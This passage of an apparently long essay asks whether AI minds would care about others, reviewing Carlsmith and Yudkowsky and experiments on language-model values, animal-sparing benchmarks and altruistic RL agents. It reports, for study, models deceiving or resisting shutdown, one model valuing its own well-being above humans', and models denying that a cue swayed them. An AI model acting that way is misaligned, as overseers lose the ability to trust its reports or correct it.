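Carlsmith thinks being nice includes giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, whatever else they want. Preference utilitarianism takes this to the extreme. A pure preference utilitarian has no projects of its own and tries only to satisfy everyone's preferences, so it could fairly claim to be as accommodating as a mind can be. This may appeal to people who dislike the idea of imposing their will on the universe.

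Carlsmith rejects the pure view because it has trouble with possible people, paperclip maximizers and sadists. If the preferences of possible people count, an AI could do enormous good by creating trillions of beings whose only wish is for two and two to make four. If they don't count, the AI needs some other standard for deciding whom to create. If paperclip maximizers copied themselves until there were a trillion of them, they would outnumber eight billion humans by 125 to one, and giving each preference equal weight would mean turning the Earth into paperclips. And if a thousand sadists would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from watching a torture that takes 500 units from the victim, the torture would increase total satisfaction.

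The first two problems concern scope and amount. The sadist case is different, because some preferences should perhaps get no weight at all. Carlsmith recommends something more limited than the pure view. He thinks we should not kill or enslave an alien, and should help it on its own terms when that takes little effort, but we need not adopt its preferences as our own, especially if they are evil and not just meaningless to us. Carlsmith accepts that calling preferences evil relies on our own values, so an alien as nice as he wants us to be might judge different preferences evil.

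Carlsmith would apply the same standard to humans. Yudkowsky once proposed that a team able to build an extremely advanced and reliable AI should have it carry out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, not just what the team would want. His reasons included fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks those reasons plausibly extend to AIs with different values, if AIs whose interests matter morally already exist by then. He is also unusually open to tolerating AIs that may not be conscious, since aliens with a different idea of what makes a mind matter might conclude that humans lack it.

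### How far invented cases can take us

If a writer can describe a mind that cares greatly about others but that humans would still fight, then such a mind is at least conceivable, and concern for others need not take a familiar form. These stories can also reveal disagreements that people did not know they had. Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about the Superhappies after reading the same story, so different information can't explain their disagreement. Some tried to avoid the choice by suggesting that a hidden power controlled both alien species, but many of the others accepted the situation and still disagreed. Because these readers were volunteers on an internet forum, their comments don't show how opinion divides among people in general.

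These stories, like the parable of the Horde, are not evidence of how likely any of these minds is, because whatever would settle the question is built into them. Carlsmith asks us to suppose that we know the paperclip lovers will stay honest once they are powerful, which nobody knows about an AI. The supplement's list of ways for an AI to care a little doesn't show that success is unlikely either, even if most of the entries are failures. Children left with a babysitter are nearly always fine, though anyone could write an equally long list of ways for the babysitter to misunderstand a request to look after them.

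Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that babysitters share an enormous number of unspoken values with the parents who hire them. They would be right, but today's AIs learn from a vast amount of human writing, and we can't determine by thought experiment how many of those values they pick up from it.

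## Experiments on AI systems

Language models are the AI systems that researchers can most easily question about other minds, but they are awkward evidence about alien values because they learn by predicting human writing. A model that would rather save a stranger than receive a million dollars may have picked up that preference from the many people who wrote that one should. Its preference is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would come to care about strangers without learning to from humans.

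A language model has never had a body, parents or allies. If it cared about others, concern could pass from one kind of mind to another through writing alone. That would count against the prediction that the AIs people actually build will have alien values. It would not show that concern arises without a human history, since the writing is a product of that history.

### How strange the models' motives are

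Yudkowsky and Soares make that prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards. They think these drives would produce good behaviour in familiar situations but lead to catastrophe if the AI became much more powerful or faced situations unlike its training. Carlsmith questions the first step of this argument in an essay he wrote about the book shortly before joining the AI developer Anthropic.

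Carlsmith's main reason is that a model learns from human text first, so it probably has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone rewards it for being honest or helpful. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want to maximize their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith grants that a mind can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks that understanding a concept this early makes it more likely to shape what the AI ends up wanting.

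Carlsmith also points out that fairly basic training has produced models that behave well and mostly continue to do so in somewhat unfamiliar situations. When models deceive people or resist shutdown, they usually seem to be pursuing something a human can recognize, such as finishing a task. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a goal that seemed very alien. He complains that pessimists count each strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard without counting the lack of more incidents as evidence that it is easy.

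The complaint is fair, but good behaviour from models with little power is weak evidence of how they would behave with a lot of it. Carlsmith himself finds it quite plausible that the motives of both current and stronger models would look very strange if we really understood them. He got a "creepy" feeling from some models' written reasoning during tests for scheming.

Image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use even though they make mistakes no human would make. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks an AI with alien drives might be safe, even if it cared about no one, as long as it consistently refused to deceive people or seize power. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this in AIs smarter than humans. An AI that behaved this way would be like his law-abiding paperclip lovers, who make good neighbours whether or not they value how their neighbours' lives go. Developers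 could therefore succeed in making AI safe without making it cosmopolitan.

### Constitutions that favour cosmic norms

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, a March 2026 project by the author who broke Bostrom's cosmic host into five assumptions, tested whether a constitution could steer language models towards evidential cooperation and the host's norms. Here, a constitution is a document in the prompt that sets out what the model should value.

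The author began with a 37-clause imitation of an early Anthropic constitution and had six imaginary delegates amend each clause. Five represented schools of human ethics, such as Kantianism and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. Language models did most of the drafting. One of the resulting constitutions treated the cosmic host as 10 per cent likely to exist, and another as 90 per cent likely.

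Language models also wrote the 30 test scenarios, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each scenario, the model being tested had to choose between an answer that put human welfare first, one that reduced suffering and one that followed cosmic norms. Most models went through the scenarios only three times.

Without a constitution, models from different developers gave noticeably different answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare. Its successor, Opus 4.6, chose human welfare about 20 percentage points less often. It chose human welfare 53 per cent of the time, less suffering 40 per cent and cosmic norms 7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 strongly favoured less suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18 per cent of the time, more than the Claude Opus and GPT models did. Models with freely available weights gave the most balanced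 answers.

The 90 per cent constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of cosmic answers by 17 points, to 35 per cent, but Opus 4.6's by only 3 points. GPT-5.1 chose cosmic norms less often than before. Opus 4.5 moved 18 points away from human welfare, but 15 of those points went to reducing suffering. Each of the 30 scenarios accounts for 3.3 points, so the shift amounts to about one changed answer for Opus 4.6 and about five for Gemini. Even with this constitution, Gemini ranked the cosmic answer last in 53 per cent of cases.

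Gemini might have been responding to the talk of aliens rather than to the reasoning. To check, the author wrote a constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only abstract advice about decisions, such as choosing policies that would work if similar agents everywhere adopted them. This version moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points, 8 more than the full constitution did. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro moved by 26 points, compared with 12 under the full one. Opus 4.6 again hardly changed.

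This suggests that Gemini was following the structure of the argument, but the full constitution also gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and the stripped version did not. Removing that rule could have increased the number of cosmic answers by itself. In a scenario called "Empathy Engine", which involves trillions of suffering simulated agents, several models chose the cosmic answer until they were given the full constitution, then switched and cited its rule about suffering.

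The models also answered questions on which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. The 90 per cent constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro by 29 points towards the evidential answers and Opus 4.5 by 12 points. Opus 4.5 had moved only 4 points towards cosmic norms in the scenarios, so a model can adopt some of the reasoning behind evidential cooperation without adopting the host's norms.

The experiment measures how far a model will follow a document, so these results don't show that a model holds cosmopolitan values. The cosmic answer also may not be the most cosmopolitan, since the host's norms might do nothing for weak agents. In the "Empathy Engine" scenario, one version of Qwen3 did produce an argument for protecting them, which was that agents who treated suffering as acceptable collateral damage would destroy the basis for cosmic coordination. Arguments from cooperation usually lack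 this step from strategy to care for the powerless. But this was one answer from a model trained on human writing, and it doesn't show that distant civilizations would agree.

### Exchange rates between lives

Another way to find out whom a model values is to offer it many choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a spread σ. In a standard model of this kind, the probability of choosing x over y is

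P = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of 50 per cent and a large positive difference into one near 100 per cent. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The largest showed circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than one per cent of the sampled triples.

To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, N, in each group and fitted the curve a·ln(N) + b to the group's utility. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of people at which their utilities are equal. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of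 some humans.

Because of the logarithm, fairly small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates. If a is 1 for both groups, a difference of 2.3 in utility means a rate of ten to one, while a difference of 0.34 means only 1.4 to one. The prompt's wording can also change the rates considerably. The original prompt asked which state of the world the model preferred, without making clear that the people in the other option would die. When a reader reran the experiment with the released code and spelled this out, the exchange rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life.

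A researcher on the study replied that the original question asked models to compare two pieces of news against a normal background, so stating the deaths explicitly changed the question. He added that exchange rates came much closer to one when models could reason before answering. The rates are therefore a poor guide to what a model would do in an emergency, when it would know who was going to die and could think about it.

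The evidence of selfishness is also doubtful. The same reader found that the smaller GPT-4o mini valued extra years of healthy life most when they went to "you", less when the prompt added that "you" was an AI assistant, and least when they went to an AI assistant not described as "you". In human writing "you" nearly always means a person, so the model may have been favouring an imaginary human rather than itself.

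Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' values became more alike as the models became more capable. They suspect this happens because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, the finding gives little support to the old hope that intelligent minds converge on the same values, since the same text could also lead models to share mistaken values.

A model can also exaggerate the values it learns. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared leading models with human value profiles, using categories such as power, tradition and universalism. Most models were closest to a single human type at the edge of the normal range. Closed models were on average 87 per cent further from the human baseline than people typically are, and open models 43 per cent further. These values came from human culture but are unusual for a human, so they don't fit either side's account very well.

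### The same model in different settings

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model keeps the same values across different tasks. They put choices inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with choices presented on their own. They collected more than 1.2 million decisions from five models, about countries and about 50 outcomes like those Mazeika's team had used.

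The broad order was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. Models consistently preferred saving lives to receiving money, and receiving money to falling into debt. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings were least stable for animals, human lives and the model's own preservation, the outcomes that matter most here. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings.

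This means that we cannot give one of these models a single set of weights w_i for different minds in the pebble-sorter formula. People vary in this way too, and many give more to a stranger they can see than to one they read about. However, the only stable result is that the models value other people's lives more than money, and most humans would agree with that even if they had little interest in strange minds.

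### Asking models what matters

In late 2025, one researcher held 20 to 30 exchanges with several models, asking them to work out what matters. The researcher told most of them to reason from first principles, question their assumptions and ignore popular opinion. They usually answered that suffering, well-being and consciousness matter. A version of Mistral with so little safety training that it would explain how to build a bomb gave much the same answer.

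The researcher took this as a sign that the models were reasoning about the world, and hoped that developers could use the models' conclusions to steer them. The Mistral result is evidence against the idea that safety training alone produces such answers. But all the models had learned from human philosophy, and the prompts specified a particular kind of philosopher. When asked only "Does anything matter?", the models gave nihilistic or existentialist answers. They gave more attention to virtue and justice when the researcher asked for the view of an average philosopher.

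In another test, 22 models from five developers were asked how much they would like developers to change each of 173 traits. All of them opposed becoming more deceptive or harmful. Most wanted to be more helpful but were less keen on becoming more obedient. The correlation between how much a model wanted a trait and how well the trait fitted the tester's idea of alignment was 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 0.04 for xAI's Grok 4.1. The tester concluded that developers instil these preferences and that models don't drift towards them naturally. A commenter objected that Grok's developers had deliberately trained it away from the usual outlook. Either way, learning from human text did not guarantee that a model would have these preferences.

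A model's account of itself can also be wrong. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models moral questions, including whom to save from death, and added cues such as "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups. The cues shifted choices by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points across three sets of questions. Some cues backfired and made the model favour the other group. The researchers then asked whether the prompt had contained any attempt to influence the decision. In 78 per cent of the backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference.

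### Paying to spare an animal

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, September 2026) tested what models do when sparing a weak agent uses up fuel. Each of nine models drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used two of about 200 units of fuel. A tractor that hit a rock lost ten units and was damaged. All nine models avoided nearly every rock, so they were able to steer around obstacles. Flattening a hay bale carried no penalty, so the bales helped show whether a model was protecting animals in particular.

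Every prompt told the model to act as if the consequences were real. Some also said that its score would depend partly on whether it behaved as a moral agent, without defining what that meant. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which each model drove over the obstacle. It covers the eight models with comparable results under both kinds of prompt.

| Model | Animals, with the moral instruction | Hay bales, with the moral instruction | Animals, without it |
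|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4 | 70 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 | 1 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4 | 92 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 | 95 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4 | 97 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7 | 100 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Small | 88.8 | 100 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8 | 99 | 98.8 |

About a fifth of the detours carried no penalty. An agent that gave animals even a trillionth of its concern would have taken those, yet three of the models drove over every animal they met when the prompt didn't mention morality. In one such case, DeepSeek reasoned that there was "no downside to driving over the pig." The models may have treated the animals as pieces in a game, as people do when playing, so they might not treat real animals this way. Still, the result shows that their concern for animals can disappear completely when nothing in the prompt calls for it.

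With the moral instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra spared nearly all the animals and still harvested the most corn. This was a small sacrifice, because no tractor ever ran out of fuel. Sol spared the animals just as reliably, but it also spared the hay bales, to the same degree, so its behaviour looks more like general caution than concern for living things. Claude Sonnet 5 was more sensitive to how much fuel a detour required, driving over 17 per cent of animals when it took one unit and 39 per cent when it took eight.

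All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 points. If they had no preference, all nine would lean the same way by chance only about four times in a thousand. They also killed boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. A cosmopolitan driver would have no reason to care less about a boar just because nobody owned it.

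The moral instruction's effect was also easily weakened. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3 to 18 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4 to 39. Turning off Haiku 4.5's step-by-step reasoning raised its rate from 4.5 to 94 per cent. When the researchers told Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 that the test scored their treatment of animals, both had kill rates below one per cent. These models can clearly work out what kindness to animals involves, but whether they act on it depends heavily on what else is in the prompt.

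### Agents that learned without human data

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can produce agents that have never encountered human writing. These agents are far simpler than language models, but if they came to care about one another, they could not have learned it from human writing.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, explain that self-interested agents typically exploit one another in games where cooperation would make everyone better off. In one such game, Cleanup, five players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns nothing. In another, Harvest, apples grow back only if the players leave some nearby apples unpicked.

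The researchers gave each agent an additional, internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from how well each player had recently done or expected to do. They let this network's settings evolve over many games, rather than deciding themselves whether an agent should be rewarded or penalised for other players' success. Within each game, the agents learned how to play. This resembles Byrnes's account of human sympathy, in which innate drives determine what feels rewarding and people learn the rest.

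Evolution alone is not enough to produce altruism, because altruists who meet partners at random tend to lose out. In a five-player game where each helper gives up one apple to provide one for each of the other players, five helpers end up with three apples each. If one stops helping, that player gets four apples and the others get two each. Selection among individuals therefore favours selfishness, even though five selfish players would get nothing.

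Wang and colleagues tried two ways around this. One matched cooperative agents with other cooperative agents. The other gave all five players in a game the same internal reward network. It judged the network by the group's total score, and each agent's way of playing by that agent's own score. In the example, a network that produced five helpers would score 15 and one that produced five selfish players would score 0. They report that the second method solved these dilemmas without hand-designed internal rewards.

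Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what happened in humans, who developed a feeling for others because helping was useful to our ancestors. An agent whose internal reward rises when others find apples has, in a very thin sense, a final concern for them. But the researchers supplied the information about other players' rewards and chose a form of selection that favoured groups. They varied the game, the matching and the type of internal reward, but not whether cooperation benefited the group, so we can't tell from their results whether agents would keep helping once it no longer did. The players also all came from the same population, and none of them had to deal with a mind very different from their own.

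*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), by contrast, describes an agent that learned to maximize the choices open to another agent, called the leader, and got no reward for anything else. The helper opened doors for the leader and helped it gather apples, though the helper got no reward for gathering them. In another scenario, a group of such helpers learned to block the leader's attackers. With poorly chosen training settings, however, the helper did not open the door.

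These agents help for the sake of the other's options, without any human data, so they are a small working example of a possibility that the orthogonality thesis allows. They are not evidence that concern for others arises by itself, because the designers made helping their only goal. The designers also chose what counts as help, so the helper would open the door even for a leader that wanted only to be left alone in a locked room.

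## Tests that could tell the descriptions apart

Suppose explorers find an alien machine that is taking a planetary system apart for projects they don't understand. It has left one inhabited planet alone, and it deflects every asteroid that would hit it. The inhabitants are intelligent but have never left the ground. If the machine wants them to flourish in a way that we would endorse on reflection, it is cosmopolitan. If it cares about them for their own sake but has its own idea of what is good for them, it is differently cosmopolitan. If it only needs the planet's gravity to hold something else in place, it is indifferent to the inhabitants and protects them as a side effect.

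The explorers can't trust their translation of anything the machine says, so they need situations in which the three kinds of machine would behave differently. Psychologists have had a similar problem with chimpanzees, and their experiments show how easily such tests mislead.

### Changing what the other wants

One test is to change what the inhabitants want, keep everything else the same, and see whether the help changes. Suppose they take up astronomy and start hoping a few small asteroids will pass close enough to study. A machine that helps them on their own terms should let some through, while one protecting the planet's orbit has no reason to. In the pebble-sorter formula, this tests whether the recipients' wants affect g_i, the agent's own measure of how well things are going for them.

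In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (2007), Warneken, Hare and colleagues ran a version of this test on 36 chimpanzees and 36 human infants. An object lay out of an adult's reach but within the subject's. Both chimpanzees and infants handed it over more often when the adult reached for it than when the adult only looked at it, and offering a reward made no difference. In another experiment, a chimpanzee could release a chain to let a companion through a door. When there was food behind that door, the chimpanzees released the chain in 67 per cent of the first two trials and 89 per cent of the last two. When the food was behind a different door, the rate fell from 56 to 39 per cent.

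A stricter version reverses the effect of the action. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016), in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, suspected that chimpanzees in such experiments are just attracted to an object that a companion's activity has made interesting. For some of the chimpanzees, releasing a peg unlocked a companion's food box, and for others it locked the box. The two groups released the peg about equally often, 83 and 86 per cent of the time at first, and both soon lost interest. An experimenter who ran only one of these conditions might have called the chimpanzees kind or spiteful, depending on which it was.

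Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, objected that the animals may not have understood the apparatus. Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018), in *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’*, accepted that this was possible in their first experiment but not in their second, which came after training. When the food was for themselves, the trained chimpanzees released the peg 96 per cent of the time if doing so unlocked the box, and never if doing so locked it. When the food was for a companion, they made no such distinction. This answers the objection well, although only eleven animals took part in that stage.

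An agent can fail the test because it doesn't know what others want or how to provide it. A doctor who won't bring cigarettes to a patient who has developed a taste for them also fails, though hardly out of indifference. An agent can also pass without caring about anyone, like a shopkeeper who notices that customers want umbrellas and orders some.

### Taking away the power to repay

To separate final concern from instrumental concern, the explorers have to remove whatever the inhabitants could give the machine in return. The machine may be protecting them because it expects them to build spacecraft and become useful partners. If that were its only motive, and it knew that an accident had left them permanently unable to do so, it would let the next asteroid hit.

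In *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, Nolte and Call (2021) ran one experiment in which an ape gained nothing by passing a tool to a companion and another in which it got a reward for passing the correct tool. Female bonobos sometimes passed tools to other females without a reward, but they did so consistently only when they were rewarded. The difference between the two rates roughly measures how much of the help is instrumental.

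A test can easily leave open the possibility of repayment by accident. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) put pairs of chimpanzees in neighbouring booths. One needed a stick but had a straw, and the other needed a straw but had a stick. This is a good way to give two recipients different wants, but each animal also held the tool the other needed, so a gift could have been half of an exchange.

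Past rewards can also confound these tests. Some chimpanzees that hand objects to experimenters have previously got food from caretakers for doing so, and Tennie and colleagues point out that occasional rewards produce very persistent behaviour. Training could likewise leave an AI with a habit of helping people who can do nothing for it. Changing what the recipients want might expose such a habit, because a machine that deflected asteroids out of habit would carry on after the inhabitants asked it to stop.

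The agent may also care about who is watching. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) argued that an AI would spare its makers so that other superintelligences would trust it, and that it might take millions of years to be sure no others existed. An agent that practised evidential cooperation would keep helping even if no one could be watching. So passing this test rules out ordinary trade with the recipients, but not every strategic motive.

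### Raising the price

The explorers could also gradually increase how much of its other projects the machine must give up to help, and note when it stops helping. In principle this measures e, the amount of concern. If an agent's concern is final and all of it goes to the minds in question, and it gives up one per cent of its projects for them but refuses to give up two, its e is between one and two per cent.

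Yudkowsky's essay supplies the best-known price. The Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun. At that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², and the Earth blocks a disc of area πR², so it intercepts

(R / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3.0 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the total. An AI that enclosed the Sun in a shell of collectors would give up this fraction of its energy by leaving a hole for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.

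Yudkowsky was answering people who thought that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth's share. An AI that was content with a few gigawatts could leave the hole that lets sunlight reach Earth without giving up anything. But Yudkowsky expects an AI to have many goals, at least one of which it could always serve slightly better with slightly more energy. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but in Yudkowsky's view, whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his $170 billion. Yudkowsky is right, so the small amount of energy needed to help us is no reason to expect help from an agent with no concern for us.

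Whether the sacrifice is small enough for an agent with very slight concern depends on how much the agent owns. The table assumes a galaxy as bright as 30 billion Suns. For comparison, a trillionth is 10⁻¹².

| What the AI leaves for people | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the galaxy's output |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that now reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 100 watts for each of eight billion people | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7 × 10⁻²⁶ |

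An AI with an e of one trillionth would let the Earth go dark if it owned only the Sun, but would spare it once it owned more than about 450 such stars. If it owned the galaxy, sparing the Earth would take a share of its resources nearly 70 million times smaller than a trillionth. The AI would care the same amount in each case, so we can learn little from a refusal unless we also know what the AI owned at the time. Unfortunately, an AI that starts in our solar system will need energy from the Sun before it owns any other star.

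The second row is Yudkowsky's figure for the power needed to run a human body. Even with only one star, the AI with an e of one trillionth could supply this nearly 500 times over. But Yudkowsky didn't mean it as a comfort, since someone kept alive on 100 watts might have no forests, weather or freedom. The resources needed to help people depend on what counts as helping them, so we can't use this test to measure how much the agent cares until we have settled what it counts as help.

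In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He argued that with so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thought most human societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including not killing strangers. If he is right, an AI that kills us for so small a gain either has almost no concern for us or has some other preference that our survival would frustrate. An AI that spares us may do so only because it is mildly curious about us.

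The test can also make an agent look stingy when it just favours other recipients. Commenters noted that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, roughly a thousandth of his wealth, though he would still refuse most strangers who asked for $77. A single refusal limits only the product of e and w_i, the weight the agent gives to that recipient. An AI that gave a millionth of its concern to others, divided equally among ten thousand species, would have only 10⁻¹⁰ for humans and would not spare our sunlight. One commenter imagined a future GPT-100 explaining that if it gave humans an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one too. Another replied that people would be asking only to keep something they already had, not for a gift. Many humans would find that distinction important, but the AI would give up the same amount either way.

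Explorers can vary how much an AI must give up to help people, but only within the range they control. Yudkowsky points out that we can't infer much from an unambitious friend's apparent lack of interest in ruling the universe, because nobody has offered it to him. Similarly, an AI that makes small sacrifices for people in a test may behave differently when it could have a galaxy.

### Varying who is affected

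The explorers could aim asteroids at a series of planets whose inhabitants differ in one respect at a time, such as intelligence, language or resemblance to the machine's makers. They should also aim one at a lifeless moon. If the machine protects the moon just as carefully, it may simply dislike collisions. Similarly, the model in the harvest experiment that steered around both animals and hay bales may simply have disliked obstacles.

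This test measures scope, the set of weights w_i, but an agent can also neglect somebody because of a factual mistake. Humans who would never knowingly hurt a conscious creature still disagree about which creatures are conscious, and an alien might mistake the Earth's cities for an unusual kind of coral. We would then have to correct the mistake, which is much easier than persuading an agent to care, and run the test again.

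An agent can also give weight to kinds instead of individuals. It might save the last two members of a species and ignore the deaths of a million members of a common one, as some human conservationists nearly do. To detect this, the explorers would have to vary the number of individuals and the number of species separately. Even a careful series of test planets would include only the kinds of mind the explorers know about.

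### Asking the beneficiaries

Asking the inhabitants what they think of the machine seems the most direct way to check its interpretation of what is good for them. The explorers should ask in private, because people who depend on a protector have reason to praise it. They should then tell the inhabitants more about what the machine is doing, give them time to argue about it, and ask again.

The machine may already have influenced the answers. People whom the Superhappies had altered would be delighted with the alteration, and the wish-granting AI could get approval for every step towards a result that people would have rejected at the outset. So the explorers have to ask the inhabitants as they were before the help began, or as they would have become without it. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* describes how a superintelligence might do this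 without changing anyone. It would build a detailed model of each mind, work out how the model's preferences would change with more knowledge and more time to think, and consult the result. Explorers without a superintelligence would have to make do with interviews and historical records.

The inhabitants may still disagree after reflection. Some readers of Yudkowsky's sunlight essay discussed whether people should accept life as an AI's pets. One thought it better to be a happy pet than to be dead, and noted that most people have already lived under much more powerful agents, their parents. Another objected that pets have no say in how their lives go. Both positions could easily survive a century of further thought, and it would then be misleading to report that the inhabitants approved or disapproved.

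### Trading places

Another test is to tell the machine that a stronger mind is coming and will treat the machine as the machine has treated the inhabitants. If the machine objects, it has been making an exception for itself. Carlsmith applies a similar standard to humans when he says we should try to be agents whom aliens would not fear if they learned they were about to create us.

The result depends on how we describe the treatment. The missionary sorter, who fills everyone's land with prime heaps, would be overjoyed if a stronger mind filled the sorter's land with them too. But if we describe the sorter's rule as building whatever the stronger party thinks correct, a stronger Square would cover the sorter's land with heaps of 16 and 25, and the sorter would object. The second description is fairer because it doesn't assume that the weaker party shares the stronger one's tastes.

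An agent can pass this test and still treat its neighbors terribly. A paperclip maximizer would let a stronger maximizer melt it down if this would produce more paperclips, so it can consistently do the same to us. Conversely, a parent who sends a child to bed at eight would not accept the same bedtime from anybody, and nobody thinks worse of the parent. A reader of Soares's exchange with Christiano said they would be more inclined to teach young aliens the meaning of friendship if they thought they themselves would appreciate aliens teaching them the value of "FizBralxx". This is consistent, but the young aliens might still not want to be taught.

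### Letting the agent think it over

Researchers can let the machine learn more, resolve conflicts among its goals and redesign itself if it chooses, and then see whether it still protects the planet. This tests whether its concern is a settled aim or a leftover from an earlier stage. The difference matters because concern that disappears as soon as an agent examines it is a poor basis for trust.

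An easygoing AI could well fail such a test. Suppose it leaves the Earth its sunlight because it has enough energy and can't be bothered to collect more. Yudkowsky argues that this attitude is unstable, because the easiest course for a lazy agent may be to build a successor that isn't lazy. The successor would have no reason to leave the sunlight alone.

The reflection has no natural stopping point at which to judge the result. An agent's concern might survive a thousand years of thought and disappear in the next, or depend on which arguments the agent encountered first. It might also survive because the agent had carefully protected it from examination. Most confusingly, an agent could keep the word for its concern but change what the word covers, as Habryka worried could happen with the idea of existing agents. The explorers would therefore need to repeat the other tests after the reflection,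 and by then the machine might be too powerful for them to test.

### Four invented agents

Four imaginary agents, each far more powerful than the species around it, can show how the tests work together. The trader keeps its bargains with anybody strong enough to help or harm it, and ignores everyone else. The granter spends a millionth of its resources giving weak agents whatever they ask for. The merger, like the Superhappies, blends the values of every species it meets and alters everybody, including itself, to have the blended values. The collector keeps a healthy population of each species in a perfect copy of its habitat and never lets anything change.

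| Test | Trader | Granter | Merger | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does its help follow a change in what others want? | Yes, if they are powerful | Yes | Partly | No |
| Does it help those who can't repay it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it keep helping as the price rises? | No | Up to a millionth | Yes | Yes, for a species' last few members |
| Does it help very strange minds? | Yes, if they are powerful | Yes, if they can ask | Yes | Yes, as species |
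| Do its beneficiaries approve now? | Yes | Yes | No | Some do |
| Would they approve on reflection? | Yes | Often not | Some would | Few would |
| Would it accept the same treatment? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does its concern survive its own reflection? | It has none | Unclear | Yes, with new content | Probably |

The last row is the most speculative, because a description of a mind as it is now doesn't determine what it will think later. The collector's entry relies on Bostrom's point that agents tend to protect their final goals.

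The trader adapts to what its partners want but drops them when they become weak. The collector looks after creatures that can do nothing for it and ignores what they ask for. Anyone who ran only one of these two tests would mistake either the trader or the collector for a cosmopolitan agent.

The merger passes the most tests outright and has by far the highest total score. It is also the only agent whose beneficiaries object immediately, and many people would fight a war to keep it away. The trader is the only agent whose beneficiaries approve both now and on reflection, because the table counts only those it chooses to deal with. A fairer survey would include everyone it could have helped, most of whom would have nothing good to say about it.

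The trader's respect is a means to its other goals, so it belongs with the indifferent agents that have helpful side effects. The granter and the merger are differently cosmopolitan. They care about others for their own sake, but few humans would, on reflection, endorse what they do. The collector is harder to place and needs a further test. Suppose somebody offered to replace its animals with exact replicas that behaved the same way but had no minds. If the collector accepted, it was only ever attached to the display. If it refused because the replicas could not enjoy the habitats, it has some concern for the animals, though not much respect for their wishes.

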